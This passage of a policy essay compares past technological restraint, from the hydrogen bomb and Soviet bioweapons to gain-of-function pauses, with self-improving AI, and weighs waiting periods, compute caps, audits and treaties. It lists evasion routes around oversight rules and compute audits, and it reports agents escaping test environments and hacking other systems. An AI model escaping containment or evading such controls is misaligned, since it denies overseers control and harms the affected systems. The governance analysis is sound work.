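These cases also do not refute the narrower claim that Barnett and colleagues defend, that restraint fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Cloning, embryo editing, nuclear digging and blinding lasers did not offer anyone such an advantage. Recombinant DNA came closest, since it led to a new industry, and scientists paused that work for months and then went ahead. A counterexample would be a technology that promised a decisive gain within a few years but that every capable actor gave up.

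## Restraint that failed, and what made it hold elsewhere

The hydrogen bomb came much closer to offering a quick and overwhelming advantage than cloning or blinding lasers did. In October 1949 scientific advisers urged the US government not to rush to build one. Three months later President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

### The hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which people in 1949 called the "Super", uses an atomic bomb to fuse atoms of deuterium, a plentiful form of hydrogen. Adding deuterium makes the explosion bigger, so the only limit on its size is what a plane or ship can carry.

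The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. The US Atomic Energy Commission then asked its scientific advisers whether to respond with an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of the eight members present supported one.

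Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They argued that using it would mean slaughtering civilians, and that the radioactivity from a few such bombs might affect the whole world. They saw little military need for it, because America could answer a Soviet Super with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also did not expect an American programme to deter the Soviet Union from starting its own.

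The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. The committee had concluded that nobody could be sure a design worked without testing it, and Fermi and Rabi thought existing instruments would very probably detect preparations that led to a test. A pledge might therefore have worked without inspectors.

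The five commissioners were divided, according to the memorandum that their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent to Truman in November (reprinted in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Three opposed developing the Super at that time. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control, then build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Dean feared that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly". Henry Smyth, who voted against development, replied in effect that waiting was safer because a decision to hold back is easier to reverse than one to go full speed ahead.

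The memorandum said that the Russians knew the basic ideas and could probably build a Super about as quickly as the Americans, but it cited no evidence that they had started. According to Oxford University Press, Truman learned days before his decision that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. In one well-known account of the meeting on 31 January 1950, Truman asked whether the Russians could build one, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. In a letter to Lilienthal that day, Truman (1950) directed the commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible. In March he made the work a matter of the highest urgency.

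The Soviet Union had in fact started work on a hydrogen bomb years earlier. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (Goncharov, 1996), an account by a Soviet weapons physicist drawing on the archives, describes spy reports on the American work from 1945 and a team of Soviet theorists studying the problem from June 1946. In March 1948 Fuchs handed over a detailed description of an American design. Soviet leaders took it as evidence that the United States might be close to a major advance, and in June they ordered their main bomb laboratory to investigate. That autumn Andrei Sakharov thought of the design that the Soviet Union tested first.

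The Soviet leaders were mistaken about American progress. According to the Nuclear Museum, American work on the Super moved slowly from 1946 to 1949, mainly because scientists could not work out how to study the reaction in a laboratory. So each government was reacting partly to a rival programme it had imagined or exaggerated.

Truman's announcement sped up the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme. Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates*, reports that a Soviet committee met within four days to discuss the weapon, and that by the end of February the government had ordered a one-megaton bomb. The United States exploded its first large thermonuclear device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested Sakharov's smaller design in August 1953 and a much more powerful type in November 1955. An American test helped Soviet physicists develop the more powerful type. When they heard how large the American explosion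 of March 1954 had been, they realised that an effective method must exist, and they found it within about two months. The majority of Oppenheimer's committee had warned against this, writing that mankind would be better off without a demonstration that the weapon was feasible.

If the United States had held back alone, the Soviet programme would probably have continued. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or stupidity. But holding back would have been less dangerous than Dean feared, at least at first, because in 1952 the United States also tested an ordinary fission bomb of about 500 kilotons, which was more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953. The case is good evidence that frightened governments won't hold back alone. But nobody tried the joint pledge, which each side could have checked from a distance, so we can learn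 little from this case about whether the pledge would have lasted.

### Biological weapons in the Soviet Union

Under President Nixon, the United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks. It gave up little by doing so, because germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, the country already had nuclear weapons, and a cheap way to kill millions would have helped poorer countries more.

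In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Some of them engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics, a kind of experiment that Berg, in his 1974 letter, had asked scientists everywhere to postpone.

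In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and for years Western experts disagreed about whether to believe them. Outsiders learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

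Cheating was easy because the convention provided for no routine inspections and allowed research for defence. A tank that grows anthrax also looks much like one that grows bacteria for a vaccine. None of the programme's thousands of staff exposed it for well over a decade. An American company that broke a promise about AI would probably find it harder to keep the secret, because its employees can resign and talk to journalists. A government laboratory in a police state could keep a secret for much longer.

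Without inspections, Soviet officials also had no assurance that the United States had kept its word. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the American renunciation was a fraud. He changed his mind when he toured the old American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme.

Yet the United States did not resume its programme after learning of the Soviet one. It had never needed Soviet compliance, since it could deter an attack with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union spent heavily on weapons that it is not known to have used in war after 1972. Soviet cheating ruined the agreement as a joint effort but did not force the United States to cheat too.

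### Experiments on dangerous viruses

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin announced that they had altered bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters of such "gain-of-function" experiments hoped to learn which wild viruses to watch and which vaccines to prepare. Critics feared an altered virus might escape and cause a pandemic. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this work for about a year.

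In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the White House paused federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later exempted ten of them. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and had a panel review risky proposals instead. Only a handful of projects ever went through that review.

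The government had said it would stop funding only until it had a policy for deciding which experiments to support, and the new panel provided one. The pause also visibly set back the scientists whose projects had stopped, while its benefit was preventing an accident that might never have happened anyway.

The Covid-19 pandemic, and the dispute over whether the virus had come from a laboratory, brought the question back. The government wrote a broader policy in 2024, which was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before it did, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. He also told agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed with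 no new policy, and that the NIH still seemed to be funding risky work on viruses.

The replacement, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of making a germ more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, if the consequences for society could be serious (United States Government, 2026). An independent body must review experiments that *might* have such results. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Cobb (2026) writes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy no longer relies on a list of regulated germs and is instead based on what an experiment could lead to.

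This policy is stricter than the 2014 pause, but it still works mainly through federal funding. It acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law, and it only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar checks. It mostly exempts purely computational research, including the design of new organisms, until someone proposes to make one. Scientists first decide whether the rules apply to their own proposals, and reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists say aren't covered.

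The 2014 pause failed in that the experiments resumed, but restraint returned in a stronger form eight years after the pause lapsed. Public fear of a pandemic seems to have restored it after scientific arguments alone had failed to. Relying on a disaster to renew support for restraint would be a poor plan for any technology whose first disaster might be too severe to recover from.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

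People who believe in restraint often mention Japan's supposed rejection of guns. Portuguese traders brought matchlocks to Japan in 1543. Local smiths soon learned to copy them, and within a few decades Japanese armies had thousands. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan then went back to the sword, partly because samurai hated a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained warrior from a distance. Maas's list in Verfassungsblog includes a "250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban".

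Many historians of Japan reject much of this story. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, licensed gunsmiths and restricted who could own a gun, but did not abolish guns. Lords kept them in their armouries. David Howell has shown that farmers kept many guns to frighten or shoot the boar and deer that ate their crops, and in some areas villagers may have owned more guns than samurai did.

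Gun-making did decline, and Japanese guns improved little for two centuries, but peace is enough to explain most of that. The shoguns had defeated their rivals, and after 1638 they fought no major war for more than two hundred years. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese lords hurried to buy and make modern guns. The case fits Dafoe's theory well, since a country can neglect a weapon only until it faces a threat.

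### The American supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would develop a supersonic airliner. The government agreed to pay most of the cost, and Boeing won the contract. Opponents objected to the sonic booms, airport noise and possible damage to the ozone layer. In 1964 the government had subjected Oklahoma City to more than a thousand sonic booms over six months, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. Congress stopped the funding in March 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype.

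Boeing could have continued its supersonic airliner with private money if investors had expected a profit, so this may not be a case of a country giving up a glamorous technology to protect the public, which is roughly what AI Impacts means by a resisted temptation. Britain and France built a supersonic airliner, Concorde, but only their own national airlines bought it. It burned far more fuel per passenger than an ordinary jet. The Soviet equivalent carried passengers for less than a year.

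Concern for other people was still part of the explanation, because in 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land. The ban made a bad investment worse by closing routes such as New York to Los Angeles, where a fast plane might have made more money. The American cancellation alone prevented very little, because two other programmes went ahead.

### What the cases have in common

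Six conditions help explain why restraint held in some of these cases and broke in others:

- **Few capable actors.** Two governments can agree more easily than two hundred laboratories.
- **Visible activity.** Seismometers can detect a nuclear test, but a satellite can't tell what is growing in a fermentation tank.
- **A bottleneck.** If everyone needs a scarce material or skill, whoever controls it can stop the others.
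- **A small gain from cheating.** A biologist who ignored the 1974 moratorium might have won a few months' lead, while a government that secretly built the only hydrogen bomb might have hoped to dominate the world.
- **Good substitutes.** Armies could give up blinding lasers easily because they had other ways to stop a soldier.
- **A shared moral line.** People are more likely to refuse to do something, and to report others who do it, if nearly everyone they know thinks it is wrong.

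In the table, "yes" means a condition favoured restraint. The gain from cheating is the gain that decision-makers expected at the time, because their expectations affected their behaviour more than the actual gain did.

| Case | Few capable actors | Visible activity | Bottleneck | Small gain from cheating | Good substitutes | Shared moral line | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Pause held for seven months |
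| Cloned and edited children | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No known clone, one known breach in editing |
| Digging with nuclear explosions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Given up after use |
| Blinding lasers | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ban has held since 1995 |
| Hydrogen bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Restraint broke within months |
| Biological weapons | Partly | No | No | Disputed | Yes | Partly | America stopped, the Soviet Union cheated |
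| Virus experiments | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Disputed | No | Pause ended in 2017, stricter limits since 2025 |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Controlled but not given up |
| American supersonic airliner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Cancelled, but others built one |
| Closed loop in AI research | Yes, for now | Partly | Yes, for now | No | Partly | No | Undecided |

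Cheating is easier to catch or stop when there are few actors, their activity is visible and there is a bottleneck. People are less inclined to cheat when they would gain little, have good substitutes and would be crossing a moral line. In these cases, weak temptation mattered more than easy enforcement. Conditions for enforcing restraint on the hydrogen bomb were nearly ideal, because only two countries could build it, the materials were scarce and tests were impossible to hide, but restraint still collapsed. Blinding lasers were easy to make and hard to monitor, but the ban on them has held for three decades.

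Enforcement mattered most where governments disagreed about how tempting a technology was. American leaders thought biological weapons were nearly useless to a nuclear power. Soviet leaders evidently disagreed, and without inspectors nothing stopped them from pursuing them.

These nine cases are too few and too hand-picked to base odds for a tenth on, and someone else could reasonably score several of them differently. The contrast between the hydrogen bomb and blinding lasers would remain, though, and the closed loop looks uncomfortably like the hydrogen bomb.

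### How self-improving AI compares

Few companies can train the most capable models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October, Google's best model was tied with one of Anthropic's on Epoch AI's capabilities index, just behind the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These companies are few enough to negotiate with one another, but others are following closely with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

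In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long before 3 December a publicly available closed model had first matched the score of each open-weight model. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap varies by skill, and Barry found a longer one for hacking and defending computer systems in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Companies with closed models may have stronger ones they haven't released, so their lead could be larger.

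If these gaps persist, anyone might be able to download models as capable as the leading companies' current public ones only three to seven months after those companies reached an agreement. Running a closed loop with a downloaded model also requires chips for experiments and for training each successor, so the agreement would have to cover either the developers of open-weight models or the supply of chips.

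Falling costs make the problem worse. Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In less than eighteen months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year.

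Suppose a given piece of automated research costs $1 million in model use today. If prices fall 13-fold a year, it would cost about $77,000 in one year and $6,000 in two. The real decline may be slower, because Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, and that two years later the annual decline is closer to fivefold. Even at a fivefold rate, the same research would cost $40,000 in two years. Benchmarks also leave out much of the cost of real research, such as failed attempts and the time people spend checking results.

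Reaching the frontier, on the other hand, is getting more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training the most capable models rises 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion now would be followed in two years by one costing about $12 billion. The number of groups that can build the best AI may therefore stay small, while the number that can match what the best AI did two years earlier grows quickly. Rising frontier costs would help if an early closed loop were dangerous only because it was ahead of everything else. But if any closed loop above a certain level would be dangerous, the falling cost of matching older AI would eventually bring one within reach of thousands of groups.

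Chips are the main bottleneck, and access to them is uneven. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has just 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Demand for chips still exceeds supply. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers have moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the combined share of global AI computing power used by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in 2025 at only 20–30%. Controlling the few factories that make advanced chips would therefore be more effective than controlling the best-known AI companies.

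Self-improving AI is harder to detect than the hydrogen bomb was. Satellite images can show a huge data centre, and a power company's records can show how much electricity it uses, but neither can show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a successor model. It is even harder to distinguish a closed loop from AI research under human direction, because the difference may be only whether a manager had to give approval. Only someone with access to the company's records could check that.

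Companies believe they would gain a lot from cheating, but they could be wrong. Epoch AI's economist Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers might make limited progress, because somebody or something has to divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results. But a company that is unsure about this may still not want a rival to find out first.

AI research under human direction is a good substitute for the closed loop at present, though it would be a worse one if generations became very short. Over a thousand employees of frontier companies have called for the ability to slow down, but they have not agreed that running a closed loop is morally wrong in itself. Most people are immediately disturbed by the idea of a cloned child, but few would react that way to a training run that started without a person's approval.

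Maas writes in Verfassungsblog that earlier projects were also easier to stop because their payoff was distant and uncertain, they had nothing profitable to sell along the way, and a single institution was in charge. The US Congress could end Boeing's airliner with one vote because the project depended on federal money. AI companies sell each improvement as they make it, and no single budget funds them all.

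### Where the comparison with weapons and germs breaks down

The agents that would run a closed loop also repair software and test new drugs, which makes restraint harder. Oppenheimer's committee could recommend giving up the Super entirely because the bomb had "no known or foreseen nonmilitary applications". Governments banned lasers *specifically designed* to blind people and left the useful ones alone, but AI has no separate component that exists only for improving AI. So a ban would have to apply to how companies use their models rather than to the models themselves.

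Late detection would also matter more with self-improving AI than with bombs, because the AI could design more capable successors in the meantime. If a country had secretly built ten hydrogen bombs in 1955, rivals who discovered them a year later would have faced ten bombs, or perhaps twenty. If a closed loop worked as its supporters hope, rivals who discovered it a year late might face a system several generations more capable. Inspectors would therefore have to notice cheating much sooner than they did with biological weapons.

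Like viruses, AI models are easy to copy once they escape. But a virus spreads by itself and harms people whether or not anyone wants it to, while a stolen model ordinarily needs chips and someone willing to run it. That gives defenders an extra chance to stop the model, which would shrink if models learned to obtain computing power without human help.

The most encouraging difference is who would be in danger. Gordon Dean wanted the Super partly because it might deter a Soviet attack, as a weapon its owner can control may do. A self-improving system that its developers couldn't control would be more like the wooden horse in Grace's analogy, a danger to whoever brings it in. But a government that expected to keep control would see the system as much more like Truman's bomb.

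## Laws, treaties and other ways to change the course

A government that saw self-improving AI as Truman saw the hydrogen bomb would want to build it first. Laws can change that choice by making racing less profitable. Inspections and treaties can limit what rivals can do and let each side see what the other is doing. Research funding and public argument can affect which kinds of AI people want and expect. In Dafoe's theory, competition selects the technologies that survive, which supports measures that change the competition itself. Social shaping theory also supports working on people's purposes and expectations. A strict determinist would expect all these measures to fail eventually but might still value the delay.

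### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

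In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic did not push for stricter rules sooner. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but did not know what form they would take, so a detailed law might have missed the worst of them. Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers more open about safety. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding regulation. His explanation is convenient for Anthropic, which was selling AI at the time, but the difficulty was real.

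Self-improving AI may leave little time between when it is too early to regulate it well and when it is too late. Congress can take several years to act, while Claude came to write most of Anthropic's new code in less than a year and a half. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct later. For AI, this could mean passing a law now that gives an agency certain powers and lets it adjust the numbers in the rules as evidence comes in.

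### Making a race less profitable

Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause. In the earlier low-risk example, each of two companies gained by racing whatever its rival did. Suppose a court would also charge 50 for a disaster, split equally among the companies that raced. Racing alone would then be worth 5.5, less than the 6 from holding back together. If the rival raced, racing too would still be slightly better than holding back (−1.2 against −2), so the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. With a charge of 80, holding back would be better whatever the rival did.

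Real companies can go bankrupt, though, so a penalty of ten times a company's assets deters it no more than one equal to its assets. Liability is therefore better suited to moderate harms, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers, than to the catastrophes people fear most. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says regulation should add to existing liability and obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, also warns governments against shielding AI companies from liability. Brakel directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk.

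Licensing acts earlier, by making companies pass tests before they go ahead. Amodei bases his proposal on the American aviation regulator. A qualified outsider would test each model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The legislative framework in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that developers should protect their systems against threats from inside and outside the company.

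A company could run a closed loop without releasing anything, so a licence that covered only released models would miss it. Amodei's November proposals address this by requiring companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The government could also block the training or the internal use.

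Westover (2026) objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements under heavy pressure to approve models, and companies might carry on as before with official backing. Westover also compares this approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei is open to limiting computing power instead but prefers blocking unsafe models because that rewards companies for making them safer. That incentive is valuable for faults that testers can measure, such as poor protection of a model's weights, but much weaker for deception that no test can yet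 rule out.

### A legal waiting period

The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November requires less judgement about whether a model is safe. It would work roughly like this:

1. A company finishes training a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones, which starts a clock of 60 to 90 days.
2. Until the time is up, the company may not use the new model to make future frontier models more capable. Its researchers can continue with older models.
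3. Outside evaluators, whom Amodei would require every frontier company to admit, check what the company does with the model.
4. A qualified agency can make the wait substantially longer.
5. When the wait ends, the new model can join the research.

A law requiring a wait would probably need the same exception for safety work as Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, since people could otherwise learn little about the model during that time.

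The rule would limit how quickly a company can use one model's abilities to build the next, but not how many models it trains. If building a model takes ten days, a chain in which each model helps build the next could grow by 36 models a year without the rule, but by only five with a 60-day wait.

Amodei presents the 60-day waiting period as a way to prevent a closed loop, which he calls full recursive self-improvement. But a fully automated system could wait 60 days and then train its successor without anyone's approval, so the rule would only slow the loop down. Preventing it would take a further requirement, such as having a named person authorise each generation.

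A company could also comply with the waiting period in name only:

| Way around the rule | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| Train ten small upgrades, none of them "significantly" better than the last | Measure the total gain since the last model that went through a wait |
| Never declare training finished, and let researchers use unfinished versions | Apply the ban to unfinished versions too |
| Call capability experiments safety research | Have evaluators approve exceptions |
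| Train a smaller model on the new model's answers and use that instead | Apply the same wait to the smaller model |
| Do the research on chips the evaluators don't know about | Account for all of the company's chips |

The safety exception would probably be the hardest part to police, because an evaluator could stop obvious fraud but many other cases would be hard to judge.

Even honest compliance would gain only a modest amount of time. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are highly uncertain.

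The gain is small partly because research depends on chips as well as labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of progress in AI software as proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power for experiments. If a new AI model doubled the effective labour, progress would be 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. Going without that model for 60 days would set a company back about 19 days.

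### Limiting and tracking computing power

Tadepalli's formula also suggests that limiting chips could slow research more than withholding the newest model. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after allowing for the extra chips that a company would sensibly buy for its more productive researchers.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping capability research at 15% of a company's computing power. In their example of a company without a cap, such research uses 64% and customers get 19%. They would move most of the difference to customers and some to safety research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. By Tadepalli's formula, cutting research computing from 64% to 15% would roughly halve the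 speed of progress if labour stayed the same. The real effect could be larger because AI researchers also need chips. But a company that doubled its chips could double its research computing under the same cap.

The AI Futures Project favors combining compute caps with waiting periods if politics allows. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) argues that a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has longer-term benefits.

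Governments already ask for reports on large training runs. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, and the developer must notify the European Commission. Reaching that threshold in three months would take about 3,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. A run of that size is hard to hide, but automated research consists largely of much smaller experiments. On one such chip, each half-hour run in Chen and colleagues' study would use less than a ten-millionth of the threshold.

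Tracking chips could make it harder to build a secret data centre. Amodei supports three American bills on chip exports, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security bill would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. One way is to time a chip's reply to a signal from a server. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. This could expose a smuggled chip, but it would not show what the chip was computing.

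### What inspectors can see in a data centre

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every limit on AI research depends on knowing how companies use their chips. Even a waiting period fails if a company can run the new model on chips that nobody is monitoring. Lifland proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power, and that independent auditors check the reports.

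Dean and Larsen describe on the proposal's website how this could work. A company would log every job, recording the chips and hours it used, who ran it, and which model and data it involved. The company would sort the jobs into categories, such as research and serving customers, and publish the totals.

Auditors could check some of this well. They could compare the logged hours with the company's chip purchases and electricity bills, and test whether a large training run happened as described. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of a model's weights during training. An inspector could then repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether it led from one saved record to the next.

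The purpose of a job is much harder to establish. An experiment to make a model more honest may use the same code and chips as one to make it better at research. AI companies also agree to keep no record of some customers' requests, so a company could try to pass off its own research as those customers' private work. And a researcher who gets an idea from a restricted model during a safety test can use that idea the next day without leaving any trace in the logs for auditors to find.

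Human approval is also hard to verify. A log can show that a manager's electronic key authorised a training run, but not whether she read the proposal. Auditors could look for suspicious patterns, such as 200 approvals in an hour, or submit a few deliberately bad proposals to see whether she rejects them.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company capped at 15% might secretly use 21%. By Tadepalli's formula, its research would then be about 16% faster than the cap allowed, if its labour stayed the same. The company would still gain from cheating, but much less than it would without any audit.

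### Treaties

Countries have more trouble checking on each other, because neither China nor the United States would give the other's inspectors unrestricted access to its most advanced laboratories. Brakel wants governments to invest in verification built into hardware, which might confirm that chips were being used within a limit without revealing a company's secrets. An agreement that relied on such hardware would also need a way to find chips that lacked it.

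Nuclear weapons have spread less than people feared, which is an encouraging precedent. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Maas, in Verfassungsblog, counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered, and they abandoned most of them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped by combining a promise not to acquire the weapons with inspections, though many countries also relied on American protection. But AI model weights are harder for inspectors to track than uranium and the large plants that enrich it, because a spy can copy the weights onto a few disks.

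A treaty on AI would also have to overcome suspicion about motives. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, points out that Anthropic's June warning came soon after its stock-market filing. American officials would be just as suspicious of a Chinese proposal. Inspections would help because neither side would have to believe the other was sincere.

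### Safety research and expectations

Even people who think a technology is bound to arrive can try to influence what arrives before it. One approach is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies while slowing down dangerous ones. It fits Bostrom's view that research priorities affect the order in which capabilities appear, even if they don't affect which ones eventually appear. For self-improving AI, it could mean developing reliable ways to detect deception before letting agents train their successors.

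*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies where the computing power for safety research should come from. In its economic model, a company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research, with the largest share early on, lowers the risk to 51%. If the chance is 25%, the risk falls to 14%. Under the rules Gan tested, cutting capability research as well would lower the risk by at most one more percentage point.

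This result is attractive because better models would arrive just as soon, although customers would give up some service. However, it depends on how much a company can improve safety by using more chips, which nobody knows. A 51% chance of catastrophe would still be far too high. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes progress in safety from the ability to measure risk and the ability to hold back when necessary. If safety research is slower than Gan assumes, people would need those two abilities.

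Social shaping also suggests asking who decides. The public could take part before companies' plans are hard to change. In 2016 and 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens spent five weekends studying abortion law, and the government later put the issue to a referendum. A similar group could say how long people would wait for new medicines in return for a given reduction in risk, though it could not judge whether an audit method works.

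Expectations matter most to companies that would prefer to slow down but assume their rivals won't. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never agree to one. Since then Musk has endorsed Amodei's call and Anthropic has postponed a training run, although no industry-wide slowdown has happened. Evidence that a particular rival has stopped a particular run might persuade a worried executive, but a statement that nothing is inevitable probably won't. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve, which makes it easy to endorse but hard to believe in. Clear rules would also make it more believable.

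### Where governments stand

In September 2026 a group of heads of state and government issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. According to Brakel, it was the first time heads of state had recognised that companies cannot manage AI's risks alone. World leaders also called for an international institution to govern AI. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, went further and urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe, but neither his appeal nor the leaders' calls bind companies.

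The European Union has more power. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). In December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. But The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers think the law's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, it might also cover much of the automated research inside companies.

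The United States and China have discussed AI, but neither has accepted a limit on its research. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If AI agents escaped in one country, its government could use the channel to warn the other before anyone mistook the damage for an attack. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

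Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Johnson reports that Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, had said regulating AI would be a top priority. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) considers strong legislation much more likely than before, but Trump, who prefers self-policing, could veto it. Congress will also have to decide whether a federal law should stop states from making their own. Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas.

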